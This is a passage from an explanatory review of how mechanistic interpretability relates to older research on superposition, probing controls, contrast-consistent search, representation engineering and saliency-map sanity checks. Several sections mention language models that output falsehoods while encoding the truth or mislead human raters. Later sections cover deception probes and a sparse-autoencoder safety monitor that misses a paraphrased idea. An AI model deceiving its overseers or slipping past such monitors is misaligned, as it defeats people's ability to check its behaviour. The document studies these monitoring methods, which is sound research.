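### Distributed codes, entanglement and word senses

Casper named several predecessors, and they differ in how closely they match superposition.

The oldest is a 1989 paper by the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe on "distributed coding". *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023), an informal note written a few months after Casper's post, uses Thorpe's examples to compare the two ideas. Suppose neurons have to represent 16 objects, made from four shapes in four colours. A code could use 16 neurons, one per object, or eight, one for each shape and one for each colour. It could also use just four, by giving each object its own on-off pattern, since four binary neurons have 16 patterns. Thorpe placed such codes on a scale from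 local to distributed.

Olah argued that this scale mixes two strategies. The eight-neuron code uses composition, describing an object by combining independent features. The four-neuron code uses superposition, packing in more items than it has neurons. The two strategies compete for the same capacity. For example, the four-neuron code cannot represent a red circle and a blue square at once. A code can therefore be distributed without any superposition. Olah did not claim the distinction was new, and asked readers for earlier work that had made it. Thorpe's paper anticipated the idea of packing in more items than neurons, but the term "distributed" was too broad to replace "superposition".

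Superposition is one cause of entanglement, a term whose use in deep learning Casper traced to a 2012 paper by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues. They wanted networks to separate the underlying factors that explain their data, such as an object's rotation and the lighting in an image. A representation is entangled if its dimensions mix such factors. Consider two features in two neurons, with directions (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Both neurons respond to both features, so the representation is entangled, but turning the axes by 45 degrees separates the features. No turn of the axes can separate three features in two dimensions. Bricken and colleagues make the same distinction: work on disentanglement typically looks for as many factors as there are dimensions, while superposition involves more features than dimensions. Under superposition, the usual aim of one factor per dimension therefore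 cannot be met without discarding features.

Casper's strongest example is a 2016 paper by Sanjeev Arora and colleagues on word embeddings, which give every word in a vocabulary a single fixed vector. They proposed that the vector for a word with several senses, such as "bank", is a superposition of the vectors for those senses. They also proposed that word vectors in general are built from a large stock of "atoms of discourse", of which each word uses a few. The paper thus already used the term "superposition" and described the basic geometry. Elhage and colleagues, whom Casper criticised, agree that it came first, calling it the earliest reference to superposition in artificial neural networks that they know of. They claim only to have demonstrated superposition directly in networks whose true features they had chosen, and to have given an account of when it happens.

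### What the three main papers cite

Citation of earlier research improved sharply between 2020 and 2023. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues introduced polysemantic neurons and superposition to a wide audience. They wrote that resolving polysemantic neurons is "essentially the problem studied in the literature of disentangling representations", but cited nothing in that sentence. Their 44 references include no paper on disentanglement and neither Arora's paper nor Thorpe's.

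The omission was not due to ignorance. Gabriel Goh, one of the essay's six authors, had extended Arora's idea to other kinds of embedding. The acknowledgements thank Bruno Olshausen, a pioneer of sparse coding, which seeks representations that use only a few elements for each item. The authors evidently talked to people who knew the older work, but readers could not trace that work from the essay.

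Their only stated reason for setting the older literature apart was that it tended "to focus on known features in the latent spaces of generative models", meaning the internal codes from which such models produce, say, an image. Casper replied that most disentanglement papers did study autoencoders, but he could not see why this mattered. Researchers can also use an entangled encoder to supply features to a classifier, and a 2019 paper had described a method for inserting a disentangled layer into a network. The phrase "known features" was also out of date by 2020. Elhage and colleagues, a group that includes Olah, later wrote that methods that do not require knowing the features in advance had begun to appear around 2016.

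In 2022 Elhage and colleagues opened their discussion of related work by saying that superposition "isn't a novel idea", and gave disentanglement, compressed sensing, sparse coding and neuroscience a section each. They also used a result from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover a long list of mostly zero values from a few measurements, to derive a limit on how many features a layer can hold. If the rarity of the features is fixed, that number grows only in proportion to the layer's dimensions. The rarer the features are, the more the layer can hold per dimension. Casper conceded that the discussion of related work was much more thorough. It still had gaps, and in a revised version Elhage and colleagues thank two readers for pointing out "valuable related work we originally missed".

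Elhage and colleagues also gave a more convincing reason for using a separate term. They asked about a large number of rare features, each unimportant on its own, whereas disentanglement researchers often train a generative model so that each dimension matches one of a few important factors. Elhage and colleagues suggested that superposition might explain why disentanglement is difficult.

Bricken and colleagues were the most explicit about earlier work. In October 2023 they said that their way of decomposing activations "is not new" and called the underlying problem mathematically identical to dictionary learning, computer scientists' name for sparse coding. For disentanglement they referred readers to Bengio's work and to a survey that Casper had co-written. Casper's complaint about missing citations fits the 2020 essay well but hardly applies to the 2023 paper.

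### Sparse coding of word embeddings

NLP researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find structure in word embeddings in 2018, five years before *Towards Monosemanticity*. In that paper, Bricken and colleagues credit Anant Subramanian and colleagues with this work, and credit Manaal Faruqui and colleagues and Arora's group with finding such structure through sparse coding. Zeyu Yun and colleagues later applied dictionary learning to the activations of a 12-layer transformer, but looked for fewer directions than a layer had dimensions.

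The later work trained autoencoders on transformer activations instead of word embeddings. An embedding table has one vector per word, whatever the context, so it provides no more training examples than there are words in the vocabulary. A transformer computes new activations at every position in every text, which is how Bricken and colleagues could collect 8 billion of them. They found that more data made the features look sharper and easier to interpret. Because the activations are one step in a computation, they could also study how a feature affects the model's prediction of the next word, which a list of interpretable word dimensions does not show by itself.

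They also had a reason to prefer the simpler sparse autoencoder. They tried several classic dictionary-learning algorithms, but worried that these might extract features from the activations that the network itself cannot access. A sparse autoencoder has roughly the same structure as the network's own MLP layers, so it should be roughly as capable of extracting features as they are.

These changes do not remove the older objections. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that sparse autoencoders still depend on the assumption that features combine linearly and are naturally sparse, and that researchers must check the autoencoders' output with resource-intensive causal tests, as they had to with probes.

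### Would the older literature have prevented mistakes?

Missing citations matter more if they led people to waste time or believe something false. Casper said that the difference in terminology had confused and limited him. The softmax linear unit, an activation function that Anthropic proposed in 2022, may be a more specific example of such harm. It makes the neurons in a layer compete, in the hope that each will represent one feature. Casper objected that competition between neurons was an old remedy for entanglement, used in some form by the image classifier AlexNet in 2012, and that Anthropic said little about this history in its paper.

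Bricken and colleagues reported that the method seemed to make some neurons easier to interpret but others harder, and noted that Anita Mahinpei and colleagues had found the same trade-off in a somewhat different setting. That earlier finding was a relevant warning, but reading more about disentanglement probably would not have saved Anthropic much effort. Bricken and colleagues finally gave up on training networks without superposition because of an argument about language models' loss function.

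Suppose a single on-off neuron has to help predict the next word in four equally common situations, each with its own correct word. If the neuron fires in only one of them, the model predicts that word perfectly and otherwise guesses among the other three, for an average loss of (3/4) ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires in two of the four, the model always guesses between two words, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings, even without superposition. Models trained on squared error, as autoencoders often are, need not behave this way, so studies of them might never have revealed the problem.

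Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved in 2019 that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible without further assumptions about the data or the model. For example, suppose two independent factors each follow a bell curve of the same width. Plotted against each other, they form a round cloud of points. If the cloud is rotated by 30 degrees, it looks the same, but each new axis mixes both original factors. A model built on the rotated factors can generate the same data as one built on the originals, so no amount of data will show which pair is the true one. There are infinitely many such rotations, and the argument extends to other independent, continuous factors, because one can convert them to bell curves, rotate and convert back.

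In 2025 Patrick Leask and colleagues reported that sparse autoencoders do not find one canonical set of features either. Some features from a larger dictionary added information when inserted into a smaller one, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete. They also trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first and found that many apparently basic features split into others, such as a feature for Einstein that split into features for scientists, Germany and famous people. A larger dictionary is therefore not necessarily closer to a list of basic units.

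The theorem does not imply the later finding, though the two results sound alike. Locatello's argument works only if the data look the same after a rotation, and sparsity prevents this. If two factors are usually zero, most points away from the origin lie along two lines, and rotating the plot moves the lines. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge showed the benefit of sparsity in a comment that Elhage and colleagues published. They created artificial data from known sparse features, and a sparse autoencoder recovered features almost identical to the originals.

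Sparsity causes a different problem, as the triangle example shows. When A and B are both present, the activation is (0.5, 0.87). A dictionary with the three true directions represents it with one unit of A and one of B, for a penalty of 2λ. A dictionary with a spare slot can add the direction (0.5, 0.87) itself and reconstruct the activation just as exactly with one unit, for a penalty of λ. If A and B occur together often enough, the larger dictionary gains a feature for "A and B" that the data never contained as a separate factor. The same penalty that rules out Locatello's rotations rewards these combinations, and the result depends on the size of the dictionary, which the researcher chooses and Locatello's theorem does not address.

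Locatello's paper would still have prompted a useful question about what assumptions would make the learned features the only possible ones. Few people seem to have asked it early on. Even Casper, who cited the paper when he discussed entanglement, used it to describe the aims of the field. Safety researchers had meanwhile found part of the problem themselves. Bricken and colleagues reported that features split as dictionaries grew, so that one feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, became several for different kinds of base64. They declined to say whether features are fundamental parts of a model or merely convenient descriptions.

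In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) draw on the older literature, citing Locatello's result. They argue that a sparse autoencoder's output supports a claim about one sparse description of the activations but does not show that the description is unique. They add that automatic scores for how interpretable features are can be high even for random structure. Their preferred remedy, a variant called the sparse shift autoencoder, also comes from research on when hidden factors are recoverable. It trains on pairs of examples between which some concepts change, and under stated assumptions it provably recovers the concepts that varied, up to their order and scale. If sentiment and topic always change together in the training pairs, for example, the method cannot separate them, but a user can check for this in advance.

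## Did studies that probe models for truth and other concepts skip known controls?

Unlike a sparse autoencoder, which proposes features that nobody chose in advance, a probe requires the researcher to first choose a property, such as part of speech or truth, and usually to supply labelled examples of it. NLP researchers began using probes around 2016 and soon learned that a high score could mean very little, so they developed controls. Critics say that safety researchers who later probed language models for truth and other concepts ignored the warnings and the controls.

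### High scores from untrained networks

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, compared how much recurrent networks learn about grammar from four training tasks, including translation and predicting the next word. They trained probes to label each word with its part of speech, and with one of 1,327 finer tags that describe how it combines with its neighbours. They also ran the same probes on an untrained network with random weights. The probes did almost as well there, coming within 3 percentage points of the best trained network on part of speech and within 8 on the finer tags.

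Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probes were memorising. Even a random network's activations contain information about the words it has just read, and a large probe with enough labelled sentences can learn to recognise those words and recall their tags. Two further experiments supported this. With only 1% of the labelled data, probes scored lower on the untrained network than on any trained one, and lower even than the rule of giving each word its most common tag. When the probes had to name a neighbouring word instead of a tag, they did better on the untrained network than on any trained one.

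Saphra and Wiegreffe cite this study among those in which probes seemed to extract more from random embeddings than from trained representations. In this study, that was true for the identity of nearby words, but probes for grammar did slightly better on the trained networks.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, turned the suspicion into a standard test. Suppose the real task is to label every word in a corpus with one of 45 parts of speech. The test has four steps:

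1. Draw a random label for each distinct word in the vocabulary, so that "cat" might become an adverb.
2. Relabel the corpus, giving each word its random label wherever it occurs.
3. Train a probe of the same design on the new labels.
4. Subtract its accuracy from the accuracy of the probe on the real labels.

A probe's selectivity is the difference between its accuracy on the real task and its accuracy on the control task. A language model cannot have learned the control task's random labels, so a probe can succeed at that task only by recognising each word and memorising its label. If a probe does well on both tasks, its high score on the real one is weak evidence of what the model has learned.

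Hewitt and Liang tried this on ELMo, a language model built on recurrent networks:

| Probe | Accuracy on real tags (%) | Accuracy on random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The larger probe gained 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 on the random ones, so its extra capacity went almost entirely into memorising. On a second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the larger probe did slightly better on random labels (93.0%) than on real ones (92.3%). Dropout, the usual way to restrain a probe, switches off random units during training. It did not reliably help, but shrinking the hidden layer did. Even the linear probe memorised enough to get 71.2% of the random tags right, so using a simple probe reduces the problem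 but does not remove it.

Selectivity also separated a trained network from an untrained one when accuracy barely did. A linear probe for parts of speech scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained version of the network, but its selectivity was 31.4 on the trained layer and 20.6 on the untrained one. The probe could rely less on recognising words in the trained layer, so it must have used other information there, even though the similar accuracies might suggest that the layer had learned nothing about parts of speech.

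### The dispute over control tasks

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argued against Hewitt and Liang's preference for selective probes. They proposed that a probe should estimate mutual information, the amount by which knowing an activation reduces uncertainty about the label. Any probe gives a lower bound on that amount, and a more accurate probe gives a tighter one, so they concluded that researchers should use the best probe they can train, however large.

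Pimentel and colleagues also objected to the design of the control tasks. The tasks give each word the same label everywhere, whereas in real language a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. The ideal way to solve them is with a lookup table, so selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising, even though memorising words is part of knowing a language.

Pimentel and colleagues accepted an awkward consequence of their own proposal. BERT computes its activations from a sentence, and different sentences almost certainly produce different activations, so the activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. A perfect probe would therefore measure a fact about English, not about BERT. Researchers usually want to know whether the model has made the information easy to extract. Pimentel and colleagues urged others to define "easy" properly but did not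 attempt it themselves.

They still wanted baselines, and compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector regardless of context. BERT provided more information about part of speech in only five of eleven languages. It always provided more about grammatical relations, but the largest gain was 12%, in English. Both sides of the dispute thus agreed that an accuracy figure alone was uninformative, and argued about what to compare it with.

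Later work found a problem with ranking probes by selectivity. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe based on prompts scored 74.48% on randomly assigned parts of speech, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. Selectivity would have ranked it worst among the probes compared, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper explains this conflict by arguing that control tasks rest on a doubtful assumption, that success on random labels must come entirely from the probe.

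### Measuring how hard a probe has to work

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring how easily labels can be extracted from activations by the fewest bits needed to send the labels to someone who has only the activations. If the sender and recipient share a probe that gives the correct label a probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. The recipient does not start with the probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to convey it.

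In one version, the online code, Alice sends a first block of labels at full price. She and Bob each train the same probe on that block, use it to compress the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. For K possible labels and a first block of t₁, the total is:

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(label), summed over all later labels

In an invented example with four tags and 100 words, the first ten labels take 2 bits each, or 20 bits. If the activations have a clear structure, a probe trained on those ten might give the right tag a probability of ½ on the other 90. Those labels then take 1 bit each, for a total of 110 bits. If the tags are random and every word is new, the first ten labels don't help and the total stays at 200. In practice there are about ten blocks, so the probe improves as it goes. The other version, the variational code, directly counts the bits needed to send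 the probe's weights.

In Voita and Titov's tests on ELMo's first layer, a large probe scored 97.5% on real tags and 91.9% on random ones, a modest gap. The variational code needed 85 kilobits for the real tags and 470 for the random ones. The method also prunes unneeded units, which reduced the probe's two hidden layers from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the real tags, and to 272 and 260 for the random ones. At the input layer, accuracy was higher on the random tags, 96.3% against 93.7%, but their code was still longer. When Voita and Titov repeated the input-layer comparison with ten probe designs, accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight of them, but the random tags never had the shorter code.

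### Deleting a property to see whether the model uses it

Information can be easy to extract from a model even if the model doesn't use it. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested for this by deleting a property from BERT's activations and measuring how well BERT could still predict words. Ravfogel later joined other researchers in publicly criticizing the newer mechanistic interpretability community.

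They trained a linear probe to predict the property, removed the directions it relied on, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated this until no probe did noticeably better than guessing the most common label. Removing a large part of an activation harms the model regardless of what that part contains, so they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. They then gave the deleted property back to the model explicitly to see whether its accuracy recovered.

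Before any deletion, BERT's final layer predicted about 94% of words correctly in this set-up, where BERT can see the word it is predicting.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Always guessing the most common label (%) | Word prediction without the property (%) | Word prediction without random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech (fine) | 89.5 | 13.2 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
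| Part of speech (coarse) | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes could detect where phrases begin and end far better than chance, but deleting that information did not hurt BERT's performance. Elazar and colleagues suggested that BERT might use the information in earlier layers. Across the six properties, they found almost no correlation between how well a probe could detect a property and how much deleting it hurt performance. Six properties are too few to establish much about correlation, but the phrase-boundary result is enough to refute the assumption that a model uses whatever a probe can detect.

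When the words were hidden from BERT, as they mostly are during its training, deleting information about grammatical relations cut accuracy from 57.0% to 4.7%, but so did deleting the same number of random directions. By Elazar and colleagues' rule, that result provides no evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations. The method is also limited because it deletes only what a linear probe can find.

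### Contrast-consistent search

By the end of 2020, NLP researchers had several ways to check a probe and were still arguing about them. Two years later, Burns, Ye and colleagues published the best-known attempt to probe a model for truth, *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They were concerned that a model may output falsehoods even if its activations encode the truth. A model that learns to imitate people may repeat their errors, and one that learns to please human raters may produce errors the raters cannot detect. People cannot reliably supply correct labels in these cases, so the researchers wanted a probe that needs no labels.

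Contrast-consistent search (CCS) relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. It works as follows:

1. Take a set of yes-no questions, such as "Are cats mammals?", and write each one out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No".
2. Record the model's activation for each version. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" version and the average "No" activation from every "No" version, so that the probe cannot simply detect the last word.
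3. Use a linear probe to turn the two activations into probabilities, p⁺ and p⁻, that the corresponding statements are true.
4. Adjust the probe to minimise the following loss, averaged over all the questions:

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is zero when the probe is certain that one of the statements is false. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.9 and 0.8, which are inconsistent, give 0.49 + 0.64 = 1.13. A probe that answers 0.5 to everything has a loss of 0.25, which would be zero without the second term.

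Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across all but one of the models, which was left out because it had trained on most of the datasets. The models' own answers, adjusted for any bias towards one answer, scored 67.2%, and a probe trained on correct labels scored 83.7%. The researchers also tried to mislead the models by placing wrongly answered questions before the real one. This didn't affect most models, but it lowered the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on that model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This result is the closest to the paper's purpose, but it comes from a single model.

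The loss cannot determine which answer is "true", because swapping p⁺ and p⁻ leaves it unchanged. For simplicity, Burns and colleagues scored both ways of assigning "true" on the test set and kept the better result, though they also described a way to choose without labels. Keeping the better score slightly raises the accuracy of a probe that has found nothing. A probe that guessed independently on 400 test questions, the usual number, would average about 52% instead of 50%.

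### What Casper objected to, and what CCS finds

Casper thought the approach promising but complained in 2023 that the paper did not engage with the literature on probing, although it calls its classifier a probe. He pointed out that others had already trained probes without ordinary labels. He also preferred the name "contrastive probing", and thought "self-supervised" more accurate than "unsupervised", because the method needs pairs of opposed statements. He called the points about naming nitpicks. His complaint about citations has some support, since neither the paper's introduction nor its description of the method cites any earlier study of probes.

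Missing controls are a more serious problem than missing names. The paper's main comparison usefully tests CCS against the models' own answers and a supervised probe, but it omits an untrained network, the baseline Zhang and Bowman had used four years earlier. A control task like Hewitt and Liang's would have been little help, because it is meant to show how well a probe can memorise arbitrary labels, and CCS is trained without labels.

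CCS can find the wrong feature. Its loss gives reason to doubt the justification Burns and colleagues gave for the method, that few features other than truth are likely to satisfy its consistency conditions. If half the questions name a person, for example, a probe could assign 1 to the "Yes" version and 0 to the "No" version of those questions, and do the reverse for the rest. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is exactly zero, though the probe has no information about which answers are correct. Any other yes-or-no property of the questions would work equally well. A linear probe can reach this solution only if the activations encode the combination of the property and the "Yes" or "No" answer along some direction, so experiments are needed to show how often this happens.

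Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues made this objection in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), arguing that such methods pick up whichever feature is most prominent in the activations, whether or not it is knowledge. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) traces the weakness to the subtraction in step 2, which removes the most prominent difference between the two versions, the word they end with. CCS then implicitly assumes that the next most prominent difference is the model's knowledge, but it may be something else. Levinstein and Herrmann, in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), tested CCS and a supervised probe and reported that both failed to generalise in basic ways.

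The contrast pairs may also matter more than the loss. Burns and colleagues reported that they could often find the same direction by taking the top principal component (the axis of greatest variation) of slightly modified activations. Farquhar and colleagues cite an analysis from May 2023 whose title attributes CCS's performance to the contrast pairs. It appeared within six months of the original paper, so scrutiny came quickly, even if Burns and colleagues had not drawn on the older debate.

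That debate would have been useful mainly for its general lesson that a probe can succeed for several reasons and researchers must rule out the uninteresting ones. None of the standard tests from 2018 to 2020 would have directly detected the problem with prominent features. Amnesic probing comes closest, because deleting the direction CCS finds would show whether the model's answers depend on it. But a model that represents the truth while outputting falsehoods might fail that test even if the probe is good.

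### Representation engineering

The better-known complaint, Belinkov's post about unread literature, concerned Zou and colleagues' 2023 paper on representation engineering. The method gives a model contrasting prompts, for example about honest and dishonest behaviour, and extracts a direction that separates the resulting activations. Researchers can use the direction to monitor the concept, or add it to the activations to steer the model's behaviour. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the work Belinkov found missing included direct precedents and improved baselines.

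Giulianelli and colleagues had already used a probe to adjust a network's hidden states in 2018, and Elazar and colleagues had deleted directions that probes identified. The complaint about baselines is weaker against the part of the method that changes behaviour, because a model becoming more honest when a direction is added shows that the direction can influence the output.

Changing a model's behavior by adding a vector does not show that the model ordinarily relies on that direction, which Elazar and colleagues tested with deletions. Their random comparison is also needed here, because adding a large enough vector in any direction is likely to change what a model does. A convincing experiment needs to show that random vectors of the same size do not produce the same change.

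Saphra and Wiegreffe say that more recent mechanistic work with linear probes is open to many of the older objections. This criticism is fair for studies that only measure a probe's accuracy, but less so for those that also alter the direction the probe found and measure the effect.

### Controls in recent probing papers

Researchers still use control tasks. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) builds one for part-of-speech tagging, because a probe could score well just by learning that "walk" is a verb. In the mechanistic literature, Barez and colleagues present selectivity as a check on probes and warn that a low value does not show whether a probe has exploited spurious features.

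*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to control for text position. The researchers patched hidden states from a model's step-by-step reasoning and trained probes to predict which states would recover the right answer. States from earlier in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well from a state's position in the text alone. One control gives every state at a given position the same random label, which a probe can learn only from position. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which removes any link between a state's content and its label but keeps the effect of position.

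The researchers scored each probe by the probability that it ranks a random success above a random failure, where guessing scores 0.5. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model, so they evidently detect more than position.

Three works cannot show how many other papers omit such controls, but they make it hard to argue that mechanistic interpretability researchers as a whole are unaware of them. For safety, it matters more whether researchers choose a control that fits the risk. For example, a deception probe trained on transcripts in which only some models were told to lie may detect the instruction instead of the lying. A random-label control would not expose this, because the instruction is present in the activations and correlates with the label. The shuffled control suggests a better test, which is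 to hold the instruction fixed and check whether the probe still separates transcripts in which the model lied from those in which it told the truth.

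## Do circuits and learned features fail the tests that saliency maps failed?

NLP researchers learned to use controls after their early probes misled them. Explainable-AI researchers had a similar experience with saliency maps, some of which looked convincing but barely depended on the model they were supposed to explain.

A commenter on the forum LessWrong made a version of the XAI complaint in reply to Sharkey (2025), *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, which traced the concepts and methods of mechanistic interpretability to computational neuroscience and connectionism. The commenter asked why this history left out XAI. They wrote that Olah had coined the field's name to distance his research from approaches with known weaknesses, but that mechanistic methods "repeatedly fall prey to the exact same points of failure".

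Saphra and Wiegreffe confirm the commenter's point about the name. On the point about failure, the commenter mentioned the features that sparse autoencoders learn but cited no test of them. The only paper the comment recommends is a 2017 study in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording treated a simulated microprocessor as if it were a brain. They removed its transistors one at a time and found some that only one video game needed, but it would be a mistake to call these the transistors *for* that game. Sharkey had already conceded some of this in his post. He lists unsolved problems with sparse autoencoders, beginning with the lack of a satisfactory definition of a feature, and accepts that others may reasonably see the field as a branch of machine learning. Judging the commenter's claim requires comparing the tests.

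### Randomising the model

The simplest saliency maps score each pixel of an image by its gradient, which is how much the model's score for a class would change if the pixel changed slightly. Nobody knows what the correct map looks like, so researchers often judged methods by how sensible their maps seemed.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests that do not require knowing the correct explanation. If a map explains a model, it should change when the model changes. The first test replaced the model's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output downwards, and redrew the map at each stage. The second trained a new model on images with shuffled labels until it fitted more than 95% of those labels. This model had memorised arbitrary labels and could only guess on new images. If a method draws the same map of a medical scan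 for a model trained on real diagnoses and one trained on shuffled diagnoses, the map cannot be explaining how the scan relates to its diagnosis.

The results of the weight test were:

| Method | How it scores a pixel | Effect of randomising the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Sensitivity of the class score to the pixel | Map changes |
| GradCAM | Sensitivity of the class score to the last convolutional layer | Map changes |
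| Gradient × input | Gradient multiplied by the pixel's value | Object stays visible, but signs are scrambled |
| Integrated gradients | Pixel's difference from a baseline, multiplied by the average gradient on the way there | Object stays visible, but signs are scrambled |
| Guided backpropagation | Gradient that discards negative values at each ReLU | Map does not change |
| Guided GradCAM | GradCAM multiplied by guided backpropagation | Map does not change |

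The results in the middle of the table show why looking at the maps was not enough. After the researchers randomised several blocks of an image classifier, the integrated-gradients map of a bird still showed a bird. But the map's positive and negative scores no longer matched the originals, and the rank correlation between the two sets of scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers changed. The bird stayed visible because both methods multiply by the input, which already contains the bird.

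In the label test, the gradient and GradCAM maps changed again. The guided backpropagation maps changed somewhat but still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant, although the model had learned nothing general about digits. Adebayo and colleagues also showed that an edge detector, which uses neither a model nor training data, produces pictures much like those from the methods that failed.

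### The dispute over what a failed check proves

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of test images could explain some of the failures. An image from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, contains only the digit. A saliency map may therefore highlight the digit even when the network is untrained, and it should also do so when the network is trained. The similarity between the two maps is then not evidence for or against the saliency method.

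They argued in causal terms that the task confounds the comparison between a trained and a random model, because it affects both which model researchers train and which images they test it on. They therefore repeated the comparison on tasks where the two models should look at different things. In one, they deleted the bottom half of the digit in half the images and trained a model to detect the deletion. In another, they placed photographs of objects from two groups side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a model to name the object from one group. Guided backpropagation now gave different maps for the trained and random models, and the trained model's map highlighted only the espresso.

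This shows that guided backpropagation does not entirely ignore the model. However, Yona and Greenfeld relied on example maps and judged the differences by eye, a practice Adebayo and colleagues had warned against. Their result also does not overturn the original failure on ordinary photographs. If a method produces the same map for a trained and a random classifier on the images a person cares about, that person cannot use it to debug the classifier.

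Yona and Greenfeld agreed that an explanation must depend on the model, but doubted that the check for this was demanding enough, because the plain gradient and guided backpropagation both passed their version. Passing was therefore no reason to prefer either method. A method that passes may still be wrong about which pixels matter.

### Attention as explanation

NLP researchers had a related argument over attention weights, which show how much a model draws on each word in a text. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace found that attention weights in the recurrent models they studied agreed only weakly with gradient-based measures of which words mattered. They could also often replace the weights with very different ones and get nearly the same prediction. They argued that the original weights do not explain a prediction if the model would have made it while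 attending to other words.

Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They pointed out that a trained model computes its attention weights, so a researcher who inserts different weights for a single example has not shown that the model could have produced them. As a harder test, they trained whole models to make the same predictions with different attention. They also found that on some datasets a model did about as well when it gave every word equal weight, so experiments on those datasets could not settle whether attention explains anything. Yona and Greenfeld later made a similar point about MNIST.

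Saphra and Wiegreffe observe in *Mechanistic?* that mechanistic researchers still present attention patterns as if they were saliency maps, but more often support them with causal tests. These tests address Jain and Wallace's objection, because changing what a head attends to and observing the output gives direct evidence of whether the head matters.

### The BERT illusion

Researchers often interpret a neuron by reading the sentences that activate it most. In 2021 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues did this for BERT using several collections of text, including Wikipedia and books. A neuron's top sentences often suggested a clear theme within one collection but a different theme in another. The researchers called this an interpretability illusion and found that it also affected directions that combine several neurons. One cause was that each collection contains a narrow selection of possible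 sentences, so the top examples share features that have little to do with the neuron.

The risk remains with sparse autoencoders, because researchers usually name a feature after reading the text that activates it. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested a closely related weakness in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*. They took texts that activated a feature, paraphrased them, and measured how often the feature stayed active. They used TopK autoencoders, which keep only the *k* highest-scoring features for each input, on GPT-2 activations.

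Common features survived paraphrasing nearly every time. Rare features survived 64.5% of the time on average when *k* was 32 and 49.7% when it was 128. Raising *k* also made the autoencoder reconstruct activations more accurately, so reconstruction accuracy alone would have hidden the decline. Many rare features score just above the cutoff, and a small change in wording pushes them below it. Huang and colleagues note that some losses may be legitimate, because a feature that tracks a particular word should switch off when the word disappears. But a safety monitor that relied on a rare feature could miss the same idea in different words.

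### Autoencoders on untrained transformers

Thomas Heap and colleagues (2025) applied the weight test to sparse autoencoders most directly, in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on activations from transformers with random weights and scored the features automatically. In this scoring, one language model describes a feature from examples that activate it, and another uses the description to predict which new texts will activate it. Features from random transformers scored about as well as those from trained ones, and other standard measures of autoencoder quality were also broadly similar.

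The result resembles the failure of guided backpropagation, but Adebayo and colleagues compared explanations, and a method failed if its map stayed the same for a different model. Heap and colleagues compared the scores given to explanations, and two autoencoders can get the same average score even if they learn completely different features. In that case the metric has failed to distinguish a trained model from a random one, but the autoencoder may still have found what the trained model learned.

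An untrained transformer is likely to give interpretable features because its activations still carry a lot of information about the input. Zhang and Bowman found in 2018 that probes could recover neighbouring words from an untrained recurrent network. A feature that activates on the word "Tuesday" is easy to describe, and a network can preserve the word's identity without having learned what the word means. A high interpretability score can therefore reflect the text as much as the model. To repeat the original sanity check, researchers would need to compare the features from the trained and random transformers directly to see how many match.

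### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model alone and randomised parts of the autoencoder. They trained autoencoders on activations from Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, and compared them with three restricted versions:

- **Frozen decoder:** the feature directions are random and never change.
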